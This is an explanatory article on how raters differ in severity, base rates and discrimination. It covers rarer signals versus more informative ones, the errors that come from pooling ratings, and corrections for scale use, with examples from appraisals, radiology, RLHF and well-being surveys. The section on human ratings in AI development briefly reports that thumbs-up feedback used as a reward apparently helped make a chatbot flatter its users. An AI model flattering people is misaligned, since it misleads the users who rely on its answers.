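# Calibrating Feedback to Each Rater's Base Rates and Vocabulary

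## What does a rating say about the rater?

People use rating scales differently. Suppose two readers at a magazine, Ruth and Sam, both write "excellent" on the same short story, but Ruth writes it on half of the stories she reads and Sam on one in twenty. An editor who didn't know this would count their notes equally. If the editor did know, she would probably give Sam's note more weight, but whether that is right depends on why Sam uses the word so seldom. Calibrating feedback to the rater means finding out why raters differ and adjusting for it. Psychologists have worked on this problem for about a century, mostly with employee appraisals and examinations. Designers of recommender systems and developers of AI models later found it in their own data.

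### Terms

A *rater* is any person or model that gives feedback, and an *item* is whatever the feedback is about. Ruth is a rater, and a story on her desk is an item. A *signal* is one unit of feedback, such as the word "excellent", a four-star rating or a thumbs-up. Silence can be a signal too. *Latent quality* is the property that ratings should measure but nobody observes directly, which here is how good the story is. A rater's *base rate* for a signal is the share of items on which the rater uses it. Ruth's base rate for "excellent" is 50%, and Sam's is 5%.

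A *threshold* is the level of perceived quality at which a rater switches to the next higher signal. If Sam writes "good" on a story he considers an eight out of ten and "excellent" only on those he considers a nine or higher, his threshold for "excellent" is nine. *Severity* is a tendency to give lower ratings than other raters give to the same items, and its opposite is leniency. Sam is more severe than Ruth if his marks are lower when both read the same fifty stories. *Centrality* is a tendency to use only the middle of the scale, such as when a critic gives three stars out of five to nearly everything. Its opposite is extremity. *Discrimination* is how sharply a rater's signals separate better items from worse ones. If the stories Ruth calls excellent are on average no better than the rest, she has no discrimination, whatever her base rate.

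The definition of severity specifies "the same items" because a rater's average also depends on what is being rated. Saal, Downey and Lahey (1980), in *Rating the Ratings*, reviewed more than twenty articles from three psychology journals and found that researchers most often measured leniency by comparing a rater's average with the midpoint of the scale. This only works if the average employee belongs at the midpoint, and employers select and train their staff to be better than that. Saal and colleagues found similar confusion over centrality, and proposed keeping "central tendency" for ratings that cluster at the midpoint and using "restriction of range" for ratings that cluster anywhere. A supervisor who gives everyone between 4.3 and 4.7 out of five separates good workers from bad ones as poorly as one who gives everyone about three, but only the second is avoiding the extremes.

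### What goes into a base rate

Base rates of 50% and 5% alone are not enough to conclude that Sam is the stricter reader, because a base rate depends on which items the rater saw, where the rater's thresholds lie, and how well the rater tells items apart. Most of the difficulty in calibrating feedback comes from separating these three factors.

A small model shows how they combine. Suppose that the latent quality of the stories that reach a reader follows a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation s. The reader perceives each story's quality with a random error of standard deviation e, and writes "excellent" whenever perceived quality exceeds a threshold t. Then

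base rate = 1 − Φ( (t − m) / √(s² + e²) )

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The pile of stories enters through m and s, the threshold through t, and discrimination through e, since a larger error means poorer discrimination.

If m = 0, s = 1 and e = 0.5, Ruth's 50% corresponds to a threshold of 0 and Sam's 5% to a threshold of 1.84, which makes Sam much stricter. But Sam would also reach 5% with Ruth's threshold of 0 if the mean of his pile were 1.84 lower, as might happen if the magazine sends him all the unsolicited manuscripts. Suppose instead that Sam has the ordinary pile and the high threshold, but his error rises from 0.5 to 2, so that he can hardly tell a good story from a bad one. His base rate climbs from 5% to about 21%, because random error now lifts many ordinary stories over the threshold. The same change would not affect Ruth's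 base rate. Her threshold is the mean of the pile, so her base rate would be 50% whether she judged stories well or at random.

A signal's surprisal is minus the base-2 logarithm of its probability, so it depends only on the rater's base rate. Its likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the signal is for a good item than for a bad one, so it also depends on the rater's discrimination.

Some psychometric models give each rater one number for severity (how strict the rater is) and another for discrimination. *A Differential Index Measuring Rater's Capability in Educational Assessment* (2025) describes several of these models and notes that the usual indices of rater behaviour cover only one of the two. In *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters*, Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues (2025) tried to separate the two without assuming that all raters share a common scale. Their raters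 graded the outputs of AI models from not harmful to completely harmful, and their paper uses "severity" for how bad an output is. They assume that each rater has their own perception of harm, which rises with the true harm, and their own probabilities of using each grade at a given level of perceived harm.

Mishra and colleagues measure how well a rater responds to harm by comparing the rater's grades with a safe-or-unsafe label, which comes either from trained raters who follow guidelines or from the rest of the crowd. One measure is the chance that the rater gives a randomly chosen unsafe output a strictly higher grade than a randomly chosen safe one. The other looks at whether the share of unsafe outputs keeps rising from each grade to the next. This second measure still depends partly on how the rater uses the scale, because it reaches its maximum of 1 only for a rater who uses the lower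 half of the grades for safe outputs and the upper half for unsafe ones. Suppose a rater on a four-grade scale makes no mistakes but uses only the top grade for unsafe outputs and spreads the safe ones over the other three. By their formula, that rater gets 0.75, losing points only for being strict about the top grade.

### How much raters differ

Differences in severity are clearest when every rater scores the same items, because gaps between the raters' averages then cannot come from the items. *Too Late to Prune* (2026), a study of creative decisions in teams, had four raters score the same 148 submissions. Their average scores ran from 3.05 for the strictest to 5.36 for the most lenient, a gap of 2.31 points. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement that treats such gaps as disagreement, was close to zero. Yet the raters' scores for the teams correlated at 0.35 to 0.55, so they agreed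 a good deal about which teams did better. Because each rater scored every submission, the differences in severity cancelled in the averages across raters, and correcting for them left the team scores unchanged. If the raters had differed only in severity, the correlations would have been close to 1, so they must have differed in other ways too.

Such complete designs are rare at work, where people mostly rate those they happen to work with. Psychologists there use a variance decomposition, which splits the total variation in a set of ratings according to which ratings move together. If all of a manager's raters mark her high, the analysis attributes this to the manager. If one rater marks her high on every question and the others do not, it attributes this to that rater. Variation without any pattern counts as random error.

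The best-known result of this kind comes from *Understanding the latent structure of job performance ratings* (Scullen, Mount and Goff, 2000), which used two samples, of 2,350 and 2,142 managers. Seven people rated each manager on three dimensions of performance: two bosses, two peers, two subordinates and the manager. The raters' idiosyncratic tendencies accounted for 62% of the variance in one sample and 53% in the other. The managers' actual performance, both general and on specific dimensions, accounted for 21% and 25%, and random error for 11% and 18%. Taken at face value, these figures mean that a performance rating contains more than twice as much information about the rater as about the person rated.

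"Idiosyncratic" covers everything that one rater's marks for a manager share with each other but not with anyone else's. A boss who is hard on everybody produces this pattern, and so does a boss who is fair to everybody else but thinks poorly of this one manager. An analysis that labels raters by position (first boss, second boss and so on) cannot separate the two, so the 62% is not an estimate of severity.

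The split between the remaining parts is also disputed. Hoffman, Lance and colleagues (2010), in *Rater Source Effects Are Alive and Well After All*, analysed two large samples with the same seven-rater layout and found a similar idiosyncratic share, 55% on average. But they attributed 22% to the rater's role, meaning a view shared by raters in the same role, such as bosses or peers, and only 3.5% to general performance. They argue that the statistical model Scullen and colleagues chose is known to count some role variance as performance. If they are right, there is more reason to doubt that ratings are a plain record of performance, and also more reason to collect them from several kinds of colleague.

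Jackson, Michaelides and colleagues (2020), in *The Implications of Unconfounding Multisource Performance Ratings*, objected in turn that Hoffman and colleagues had not identified individual raters. Hoffman's group had picked two at random from each role and called them rater 1 and rater 2, so another random draw might have given different results. Jackson's group kept track of who rated whom. In a later paper on the same database, *Uncertainty about Rater Variance and Small Dimension Effects Impact Reliability*, they looked only at supervisors, which let them separate severity from the rest. One sample had 392 managers at a British manufacturer and 244 supervisors, with about two supervisors rating each manager. The supervisor's general severity or leniency accounted for roughly 17% to 22% of the variance, depending on how the researchers averaged the scores. The supervisor's view of a particular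 manager accounted for another 26% to 34%, and the manager's general standing for 29% to 50%.

This result is more useful for calibration. Subtracting each supervisor's average would remove the 17% to 22% but leave the larger part, the particular views, unchanged. It would also do some harm, because a supervisor with an unusually good team should have a high average. In the other sample, from several client organisations, the design did not allow these two parts to be separated, and the rater's part as a whole was between 39% and 51%.

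These percentages, including the 62% for the rater's influence, depend on which effects the model includes. When the 2020 analysis put all the roles into one model, with 1,495 raters for the same 392 managers, differences connected with roles accounted for more than half of the variance in the dimension scores, and the share for the individual rater's view of a manager within a role fell to 8%. Jackson and colleagues explain that the shares must add up to 100%, so adding a large effect makes the others look small. It is still safe to say that raters differ a great deal, and that severity is a substantial part of the difference but not most of it.

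Researchers disagree about whether these differences are errors. Personnel psychologists usually treat all variation between raters as unreliability, which gives a supervisor's overall rating a reliability of only about 0.52. Murphy and DeShon (2000) rejected that practice in *Interrater correlations do not estimate the reliability of job performance ratings*, arguing that rater effects are systematic and so cannot count as random measurement error. If one supervisor knows an employee from meetings with clients and another from managing deliveries, their ratings may differ and both be right. Schmidt, Viswesvaran and Ones called the proposal radical and defended the simpler model, which treats two raters as interchangeable versions of one test. *Progress in psychometrics* is the reply to them.

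Jackson and colleagues estimated how reliable supervisors' ratings would be if some of the systematic differences between supervisors were information rather than error. In assessment centres, where candidates go through several job simulations, 34% to 38% of the variance comes from raters noticing that a candidate does better in one exercise than in another. If the same fraction of the supervisors' systematic differences were information, the reliability of an overall rating in the manufacturing sample would rise from 0.50 to as much as 0.69. Because the fraction comes from a different setting, this figure indicates how much reliability could change, but it doesn't establish how much of the supervisors' disagreement is information.

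### Human ratings in AI development

Much of the recent evidence on raters comes from companies and researchers who use human feedback to train AI models. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe the standard procedure. People see two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. A *reward model*, usually a language model whose output layer the developers have replaced with one that produces a single number, then learns to give each answer a score r such that

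P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

where e is now the base of natural logarithms. An answer that scores one point higher than its rival should win about 73% of the time. Only differences between scores matter here, since adding ten points to every answer changes none of the probabilities. In a last step the developers train the language model itself to produce answers with high scores, with a penalty for straying too far from the model they started with. The score plays the part of latent quality: nobody observes it, and the reward model has to infer it from the choices of many different people. Evaluation often rests on the same kind of data, as in "arena" rankings, which put models in order according to which of two answers people prefer.

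Other feedback reaches AI developers one answer at a time. Safety raters grade single outputs, as in the data of Mishra and colleagues, and ChatGPT users can press thumbs-up or thumbs-down. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on sycophancy*, the company added these ratings as an extra reward signal in an April 2025 update, and it suspects that this change, combined with others, helped make the model flatter its users. OpenAI also compares candidate models by their total thumbs-up and thumbs-down counts among small groups of users. Such counts combine ratings from people who press the buttons at very different rates and have seen different answers.

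## When does a rarely used signal carry more information?

Sam's "excellent" is rarer than Ruth's, so it should surprise the editor more, and surprisal measures how much more. *A Review of the Application of Information Theory to Clinical Diagnostic Testing* (Benish, 2020) explains surprisal for medical tests, which resemble ratings because the result is evidence about something nobody can see directly, in this case whether a patient is ill. Benish requires that a less probable event have a higher surprisal, and that the surprisals of two independent events add up when both happen. Only a logarithm meets both requirements, so surprisal is defined with one. With base 2, a coin landing heads has a surprisal of 1 bit, and each halving of the probability adds another bit. Ruth's "excellent" therefore has a surprisal of 1 bit, and Sam's has 4.32 bits.

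### Why surprisal is not evidence

Weighting the two notes by these numbers can mislead the editor, because a note can be hard to predict without being informative about the story. Suppose a third reader, Max, never opens the manuscripts and writes "excellent" on a random 1% of them. His "excellent" has a surprisal of 6.64 bits, more than Sam's, but the editor learns nothing about the story from it because Max picks stories at random.

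Zarcone, van Schijndel and colleagues (2016), in *Salience and Attention in Surprisal-Based Accounts of Language Processing*, retell an example of this from the researchers Itti and Baldi. When a television shows random static, nobody can predict the pixels of the next frame, so every frame has a very high surprisal. But once the viewer realizes that something is wrong with the set, further static is of no interest. *Novelty or Surprise?* makes the general point that an observation that is improbable under both of two hypotheses has a high surprisal but little effect on what the observer believes. This holds only if the two probabilities are about equal. An observation with probabilities of 1% and 0.01% is improbable under both hypotheses, but a hundred times more probable under one than under the other.

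The likelihood ratio is the probability that a rater uses a word for a good story divided by the probability that they use it for a bad one. The editor updates the odds that a story is good by multiplying them by this ratio. Max is as likely to write "excellent" on a bad story as on a good one, so his ratio for that word is 1 and the odds don't change.

People like Max are a familiar problem in crowdsourcing, where researchers pay many strangers to label data. Raykar and Yu (2011), in *Ranking annotators for crowdsourced labeling tasks*, called annotators who label at random "spammers" and proposed a score that is near zero for them and near one for good annotators. Han, Adıgüzel and Carpenter (2024), in *Crowdsourcing with Difficulty*, define a spammy rater as one whose rating does not depend on the item. Their example rates 40% of items positive regardless of what the items are like, so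 a spammer's signal can also be common. They call a rater adversarial if the rater is more likely to give a positive rating to a negative item than to a positive one, which makes the likelihood ratio less than 1. A rare "excellent" from such a rater, who may have misread the scale, is evidence that the story is bad.

### Two raters compared

Suppose 20% of items are good and the rest are bad. Rater A uses "excellent" for 90% of the good items and 40% of the bad ones. Rater B uses it for 20% of the good items and 1% of the bad ones.

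Out of 1,000 items, 200 are good and 800 are bad. Rater A calls 180 good items and 320 bad ones "excellent", so an item that A calls excellent has a 36% chance of being good. Rater B uses the word for only 40 good items and 8 bad ones, so for B the chance is 83%. A is more useful when the word is missing. Only 20 of the 500 items that A doesn't call excellent are good, or 4%. B doesn't use the word for 952 items, and 160 of them are good, or 17%, which is close to the base rate of 20%.

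| | Rater A | Rater B | Max |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate of "excellent" | 50% | 4.8% | 1% |
| Surprisal of "excellent" | 1 bit | 4.38 bits | 6.64 bits |
| Likelihood ratio of "excellent" | 2.25 | 20 | 1 |
| Chance the item is good, with "excellent" | 0.36 | 0.83 | 0.20 |
| Chance the item is good, without it | 0.04 | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| Information from one "excellent" | 0.10 bits | 1.34 bits | 0 |
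| Average information per item rated | 0.13 bits | 0.07 bits | 0 |

The chance that a praised item is good depends on the share of items that are good, although the likelihood ratio does not. If only 1% of items were good, praise from B, with a likelihood ratio of 20, would raise the chance that an item is good from 1% to 17%.

The last two rows of the table rely on *entropy*, a measure of uncertainty equal to the average surprisal over all possible outcomes. When 20% of items are good, the entropy is 0.72 bits per item, which is how much information a rater who never made a mistake would supply.

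A natural way to measure what the editor learns from one note would be to subtract the entropy after the note from the entropy before it. This fails for A. After A's "excellent", the chance that the item is good is 36%, which is closer to even odds than 20%, so the entropy has risen to 0.94 bits. The editor is less certain than before, although she has learned something. Benish instead uses *relative entropy*, which measures how far the probabilities have moved. If g is the chance that the item is good after the note, then here

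information = g · log₂(g / 0.2) + (1 − g) · log₂((1 − g) / 0.8)

This gives 0.10 bits for A's "excellent" and 1.34 bits for B's. *Mutual information* is the average of this quantity over all the rater's possible responses, including leaving the word out. A supplies 0.10 bits on the half of the items A calls "excellent" and 0.16 bits on the other half, for an average of 0.13. B supplies 1.34 bits on the 4.8% of items B calls "excellent" and only 0.005 bits on each of the others, for an average of 0.07. So B's "excellent" carries about thirteen times as much information as A's, but A gives the editor almost twice as much information per item on average.

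Skill cannot fully make up for this. The mutual information between a signal and quality cannot exceed the signal's entropy, and a yes/no signal with a base rate of 1% has an entropy of only 0.08 bits. A perfect judge who praised one item in a hundred would therefore supply less information per item than A, who praises 40% of the bad items.

### The threshold model

The quality of most items is a matter of degree. The earlier model of Ruth and Sam, which uses thresholds and perceptual error, gives a version of the same result when quality varies continuously.

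Let quality Q follow a standard normal distribution. Rescale perceived quality X to the same mean and standard deviation, and let r be the correlation between Q and X. For example, if the perceptual error has a standard deviation of 0.75, r is 0.8. The rater praises the share p of items that he perceives as best, which are those with X above a cut-off c, where 1 − Φ(c) = p.

For two normal variables of this kind, the expected quality of an item with perceived quality X is rX. The expected quality of a praised item is therefore r times the average of X among the items above the cut-off. That average is φ(c)/p, where φ is the standard normal density (the height of the bell curve), so

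expected quality, given praise = r · φ(c) / p

Since quality averages zero over all the items, the ones without praise must balance the ones with it:

expected quality, given no praise = −r · φ(c) / (1 − p)

How much of the variation in quality does one such rating explain? Squaring the two expected values and weighting them by p and 1 − p gives

share of variance explained = r² · φ(c)² / (p · (1 − p))

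With r = 0.8 for everyone, the results for Ruth's base rate, Sam's, and a still rarer one are as follows.

| Share praised | Expected quality, given praise | Expected quality, given no praise | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.64 | −0.64 | 41% |
| 5% | 1.65 | −0.09 | 14% |
| 1% | 2.13 | −0.02 | 5% |

When a rater praises one item in a hundred instead of one in two, the expected quality of a praised item more than triples, but praise explains about a ninth as much variance.

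Which of these matters more depends on the editor's task. Suppose she has a hundred stories and room for five. Sam has praised about five, with an expected quality of 1.65. Ruth has praised fifty, and five drawn at random from those have an expected quality of only 0.64. But if the editor wants to discard the worse half of the pile, she can use Ruth's notes to keep fifty stories that average 0.64. Using Sam's notes, she would keep his five favourites and forty-five stories drawn at random from the rest, which together average 0.09. Benish notes that information theory takes no account of what outcomes are worth, so in medicine, learning that a patient with even odds of survival has died counts for 1 bit, the same as a coin toss.

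Villemaud, Sankagiri and Grossglauser (2025), in *Ranking Items from Discrete Ratings*, study a version without perceptual error. Each user rates an item positively if its score exceeds the user's threshold, so a user's ratings can order two items only if the threshold lies between them. A user who praises a share p of items can order 2p(1 − p) of all pairs, which is 50% for Ruth, 9.5% for Sam and 2% for someone who praises one item in a hundred. Sam can order some pairs that Ruth cannot, because Ruth praises both stories. Villemaud and colleagues conclude that a platform needs users with varied thresholds, especially in the range where most items lie.

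A single rater can also use several thresholds. Benish describes a study of exercise electrocardiograms, where a larger dip in one part of the trace points to heart disease. A dip of at least 1 mm occurs in 65% of patients with the disease and 15% of those without, so counting it as positive gives a likelihood ratio of about 4. A dip of at least 2.5 mm occurs in only 19.5% and 0.5% of those groups, a ratio of 39. Doctors who record the size of the dip in six grades have both the common, weak signal and the rare, strong one. Reducing the six grades to yes or no loses about a third of the information over most of the range of prior probabilities. A reader can similarly use more than one grade by writing "good" on many stories and "excellent" on a few of those.

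### Threshold and discrimination

A and B look like very different raters, but most of the difference lies in where they put their thresholds. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people tell faint signals from noise, makes it possible to check. It describes a rater by two numbers. *Sensitivity*, written d′, is the distance between the average perceived quality of good items and that of bad ones, in standard deviations of the perceptual noise, and corresponds to discrimination. The *criterion* is the threshold. If the noise is normal and has the same spread for good and bad items, then

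d′ = z(share of good items praised) − z(share of bad items praised)

where z converts a share into the corresponding point on the standard normal distribution. A's d′ is 1.28 + 0.25 = 1.53, and B's is −0.84 + 2.33 = 1.49 (1.48 before rounding the two parts). They tell good items from bad ones about equally well. Measured from the average bad item, A's criterion is at 0.25 and B's at 2.33.

A rater who changes the criterion for praise but keeps the same discrimination moves along an ROC curve, which plots the share of good items praised against the share of bad items praised. The likelihood ratio of praise is the slope of the line from the origin to the rater's point on the curve. Chan, Gentzkow and Yu (2021), in *Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill*, note that the curve is concave as long as a higher perceived value always means a higher chance that the case is positive. On a concave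 curve, as the rater gets stricter, the point moves towards the origin and the line gets steeper or keeps its slope. So if two raters on the same curve see the same items, praise from the one who praises less often has at least as high a likelihood ratio. This result does not require normal distributions.

In *Radiologists' Performance at Reduced Recall Rates in Mammography*, Mohd Norsuddin, Mello-Thoms and colleagues (2019) made a signal rarer by limiting how many women radiologists could recall for further tests. Five radiologists read the same 200 mammograms, 20 of which showed cancer, in three sessions at least two months apart. They could recall any number of women in the first session, up to 30 in the second and up to 20 in the third. With no limit, the median radiologist recalled 25% of the cases, including 80% of the cancers and 19% of the normal cases, a likelihood ratio of about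 4. With a limit of 20, the median radiologist recalled 55% of the cancers and 5% of the normal cases, a ratio of 11.

The researchers conclude that the limit made the radiologists perform worse, partly because the area under the ROC curve, a measure of discrimination, fell from 0.84 to 0.75. But the radiologists gave confidence scores only to the cases they recalled, so a shorter list left fewer cases to rank, which alone would lower the area. Calculated from the median shares, d′ was 1.72 in the first session and 1.77 in the last. The radiologists seem to have moved their thresholds and discriminated about as well as before, but the study can't confirm this because it had only five readers, who all went from the loosest limit to the strictest.

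The rarer signal also carried no less information per case. By the same medians, the mutual information was about 0.11 bits in both sessions. When the radiologists chose freely, they recalled 25% of cases although only 10% showed cancer, which was too many to be the most informative rate. In general there is a best base rate, and a rater who gives a signal such as praise more or less often than that conveys less information per item. In an example Benish works out, 20% of patients are ill, the test has a d′ of 1, and the most informative cut-off gives a positive result for about a third of the patients.

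Dutch breast screening shows a similar trade-off. According to *Delayed breast cancer diagnosis after repeated recall at biennial screening mammography*, doctors recalled 1.2% of screened women in 1997–2006, and 41% of those recalled had cancer. In 2007–2016 they recalled 2.8%, and 23% had cancer, but screening found 6.6 cancers per 1,000 examinations, up from 5.0. That is about 16 more recalls and 1.6 more cancers found per 1,000 examinations, or one more cancer for every ten extra recalls. Other things may also have changed between the two periods, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the recall threshold.

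### When rarity misleads

A rarer signal usually carries more information if the raters see similar items, tell good items from bad about equally well, and use the signal in response to quality. Any of these conditions can fail, and the rarer signal may then carry less information.

A rare "excellent" can indicate lower quality than a common one if it is rare because the rater reads poorer items. With an error of 0.5, as in the original example, a story that Ruth calls excellent has an expected quality of 0.71. If Sam reads the same kind of pile with a threshold of 1.84, a story he calls excellent has an expected quality of 1.85. But if he has Ruth's threshold and reads a poorer pile, the stories he praises have an expected quality of about zero, the average of Ruth's whole pile, even though his "excellent" is still ten times rarer than hers. Almost everything he reads is then poor, so the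 stories that pass his threshold are more often ones he has overrated.

Poor discrimination has a similar effect. If Sam has the ordinary pile, the high threshold and an error of 2, he still praises fewer than half as many stories as Ruth, but the expected quality of the stories he praises is 0.62, again below her 0.71. The difference in discrimination must be large, though. If Ruth's correlation with true quality is 0.8 and Sam praises one story in twenty, his correlation has to fall below 0.31 before his praise means less than hers.

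Base rates can also differ because raters differ in discrimination. Chan and colleagues studied 3,199 radiologists who read chest X-rays at hospitals for US veterans. X-rays mostly go to whoever is on call, so radiologists within a hospital see similar patients. Those who diagnosed pneumonia more often also missed more cases, whereas they would have missed fewer if all the radiologists were equally skilled. The researchers fitted the threshold model above and estimated that the correlation between what a radiologist perceives and the patient's true state averages 0.85, ranging from 0.76 at the 10th percentile of radiologists to 0.93 at the 90th. Skill explained 39% of the variation in diagnostic decisions.

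Chan and colleagues explain the pattern by how radiologists weigh the two kinds of error. They estimate that radiologists treat a missed pneumonia as 6.7 times as bad as an unnecessary diagnosis, so a radiologist who is less sure of her readings lowers her threshold for diagnosing it. If 5.1% of patients have pneumonia, then under their model a radiologist with a skill of 0.76 diagnoses it in about 12% of patients, and one with a skill of 0.93 in about 9.5%. A diagnosis from the radiologist who makes fewer of them is stronger evidence partly because she is more skilled, and her all-clear is also more reliable, so the trade-off between A and B disappears.

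The model gives the opposite pattern if both errors are equally bad. The weaker radiologist would then diagnose 1.6% of patients and the stronger one 3.9%, because somebody who can't tell the cases apart makes the fewest mistakes by assuming nearly everyone is healthy. A critic who is unsure of his taste and afraid of praising a bad story may behave the same way. His low base rate would reflect caution, and the editor would be wrong to read it as a sign of high standards backed by good judgement.

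A signal may also be rare for reasons unrelated to quality. Sam might write "excellent" only on stories about sailing. If those stories are no better than others, his likelihood ratio is 1, the same as that of Max, who chooses at random. Accidents also matter more for rare signals. Suppose a rater means to praise the best 1% of items, with r = 0.8, but also accidentally praises a random 1% of the rest. About half of the praised items are then accidents, and the expected quality of a praised item falls from 2.13 to about 1.06. For a rater who praises half of all items, the same accident rate lowers expected quality only from 0.64 to about 0.63.

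Agreement with other raters is a poor way to catch these cases. *Balancing Quality and Variation* (2025), a paper on spam filtering in crowdsourced data, lists agreement scores among the measures researchers use to detect spammers. If the raters make their mistakes independently, raters A and B agree on only 53% of items, although both can distinguish quality about equally well. B and Max agree on 94%, because both almost always leave the word out. A filter based on raw agreement with B would keep Max and remove A.

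## What errors follow when different people's scales are pooled?

Anyone who uses a filter that removes rater A and keeps Max is assuming that everybody uses the word "excellent" in the same way. *Pooling* means combining ratings on that assumption, which is the usual practice. Shops average their customers' stars, conferences average their reviewers' scores, and AI developers, as Liu and colleagues explain, normally fit one reward model to all their annotators' choices. Collecting more ratings shrinks some of the resulting errors but leaves others unchanged.

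### Praise gets the wrong weight

An item has a 36% chance of being good if rater A calls it excellent and an 83% chance if rater B does. If each of them rates 1,000 items, an editor who sees only the combined notes counts 548 uses of "excellent", 220 of them on good items, and concludes that an item called excellent has a 40% chance of being good, regardless of which rater said so. The pooled figure is close to A's because A accounts for nine-tenths of the uses of "excellent".

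This matters if the editor has to act on a single note. If she relies on the pooled figure and rereads only stories with at least an even chance of being good, she rereads none and misses the 40 good stories among B's 48.

The pooled figure also depends on how much of the rating each person does. If B did nine-tenths of it, the figure would rise from 40% to 58%. A platform's operators who tracked this figure might conclude that their raters had become more careful, when B, the careful rater, had only done a larger share of the work.

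Counting votes has the same problem. Suppose that both raters read every story and make their mistakes independently. A story that only A praises has a 31% chance of being good, and one that only B praises has a 45% chance, but each has one vote out of two. (B's lone praise is worth much less than 83% because A, who praises 90% of good stories, has left this one out.)

### Comparisons come out in the wrong order

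Severity can reverse the order of two items if different people rate them. Suppose that severity varies between raters with a standard deviation of 1 point, and that one story is truly 0.5 points better than another. Each story gets three raters of its own, drawn at random, and its score is their average. The difference in severity between two such panels has a standard deviation of √(1/3 + 1/3), or 0.82 points. The worse story wins whenever its panel is more lenient by over 0.5 points, which happens 27% of the time. With n raters per item, a true gap of d and a standard deviation of σ for severity,

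chance of the wrong order = Φ( −d·√n / (σ·√2) )

The chance is 36% with one rater per story and 13% with ten. It falls below 5% only with 22 or more.

Using the same raters for both stories requires far fewer people. If the same three people read both, their severity affects both scores equally and never reverses the order. With one rater in common, the chance of a reversal falls from 27% to 23%, and with two in common it falls to 14%. Reaching 14% without any overlap would take nine raters per story.

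Wang and Shah (2020), in *Ranking and Rating Rankings and Ratings*, study the hardest version of this problem. Two reviewers each read one of two papers, and the only thing known about their scales is that each reviewer would give the better paper a higher score. If one reviewer always scores between 0.6 and 1 and the other between 0 and 0.4, the lenient reviewer's paper always gets the higher score. If the papers are assigned at random, choosing the one with the higher score is then right exactly half the time.

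Wang and Shah prove that no fixed rule beats a coin toss for every possible pair of scales, but that a randomised rule does. The rule picks the paper with the higher score with a probability that rises with the gap between the scores. In their example, one reviewer would give the worse paper 1 and the better paper 5, and the other would give them 6 and 8. If the first reviewer reads the worse paper and the second reads the better one, the better paper leads by 7 points. If they swap papers, the worse paper leads by 1 point. A rule that picks the higher score with probability ½ + ½·g/(1 + g), where g is the gap, is right 59% of the time. It works because whenever one assignment gives the wrong order, the other gives the right order by a larger margin. A large gap is therefore better evidence than a small one even if we know nothing about the reviewers, provided that the papers were assigned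 at random.

A reviewer may score too few papers for anyone to estimate their scale and correct for it. Wang and Shah quote John Langford, a programme chair of the machine-learning conference ICML in 2012, who reported that the organisers had tried normalising reviewers' scores and "generally found it significantly harmful".

### Raters who use a wide scale dominate

Suppose three people rate two restaurants, X and Y, out of ten. The first gives X a 1 and Y a 10, the second gives them 7 and 6, and the third gives them 8 and 7. Two of the three prefer X, but Y wins with an average of 7.7 to 5.3. It would take ten people who each preferred X by one point to outvote the first rater.

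With many items, the rater with the widest scale can decide most of the ranking. If three raters judge independently, and the first rater's scores have a standard deviation of 4 points while the others' each have 1, the first accounts for 89% of the variance in the average. When raters judge different items, a wide scale can also separate the scores of equally good items. In one of Wang and Shah's examples, a moderate reviewer's 0.3 means the same as an extreme reviewer's 0.8, so two equally good papers would be half the scale apart, and the extreme reviewer's favourites would fill the top of the list.

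Letting the first rater win is not always a mistake, because that person may care more. If X gave the first rater food poisoning, a nine-point difference may be fair, and a majority vote would let two slight preferences outweigh one strong one. A 1 or a 10 probably means less from someone who gives most restaurants one or the other than from someone who otherwise stays between 6 and 8. But some people do feel strongly about most meals, and researchers can't tell from their ratings alone whether they have strong feelings or a wide scale. To find out, researchers need items that should look the same to everybody.

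### Groups appear to differ when they don't

Surveys of well-being face this problem because each respondent rates a different item, their own life. Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues (2023), in *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being*, looked for differences in scale use by adding 18 calibration questions designed to have the same right answer for everyone. Nine were visual, such as how dark a grey circle is or how curvy a line is. The other nine asked respondents to imagine themselves in a described situation, such as having a good or bad memory. The 3,358 respondents were American workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid tasks. They answered these questions and 33 about their own well-being on the same slider from 0 to 100.

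The researchers describe each person's scale by a shift, which moves all of that person's answers up or down, and a stretch, which spreads them out or squeezes them together:

rating = 60 + shift + stretch × (w − 60) + error

where w is the rating that respondents would give on average if they were all in the same state. The shift has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 7.87 points. The stretch has a mean of 1, and 95% of people fall between 0.4 and 1.6, so people at the two ends of that range differ fourfold in how far apart they place the same two things. Leaving random error aside, a respondent one standard deviation above average in both shift and stretch would give 81 to something that people on average rate 70. A respondent one standard deviation below average in both would give it 59.

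Most of these differences are between individuals. Age, income, religion and the other background variables explain only 7% of the variance in shifts and 14% of the variance in stretches. But a small difference between groups can still mislead, because larger samples don't average it out and make researchers more confident that it is real. Raw life-satisfaction ratings in this sample have a standard deviation of about 26 points. If two groups of 1,000 people were equally satisfied but one placed the slider 3 points higher on average, the gap would be 2.6 times its standard error, and most researchers would report a real difference in satisfaction.

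Eighteen answers are too few to correct each person's well-being score reliably, so Benjamin and colleagues correct the comparisons between groups instead. They use each respondent's calibration answers to predict how that person would rate something at the question's average level, then subtract the prediction from the actual rating. The next table shows some results from regressions with 29 background variables. "No anxiety" is a rating of how free from anxiety the respondent felt over the past year.

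| Difference in points associated with | Life satisfaction, raw | Life satisfaction, corrected | No anxiety, raw | No anxiety, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Being married | 9.7 | 8.9 | 4.7 | 3.1 |
| One step more religious attendance (of five) | 1.9 | 1.6 | 1.8 | 0.9 |
| A college degree | 2.1 | 1.3 | 3.3 | 2.2 |
| Ten more years of age | 1.3 | 1.7 | 3.6 | 4.2 |
| Being unemployed | −8.3 | −9.2 | −7.7 | −7.0 |

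None of these associations disappears or changes direction after correction, but half of the apparent link between religious attendance and freedom from anxiety comes from how people use the slider. Correcting for scale use makes a statistically significant difference to the links between freedom from anxiety and marriage, attendance, education and age. For life satisfaction, it does so only for attendance. Benjamin and colleagues attribute this to where the average answers fall on the scale. Different groups use the scale in much the same way around the life satisfaction average of about 67, but differ more around the freedom from anxiety average of 54.

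The raw averages are also slightly off because people with a wide scale count for more. In this sample, those people tended to be less satisfied, and correcting for their extra weight raises average life satisfaction from 65.9 to 66.9.

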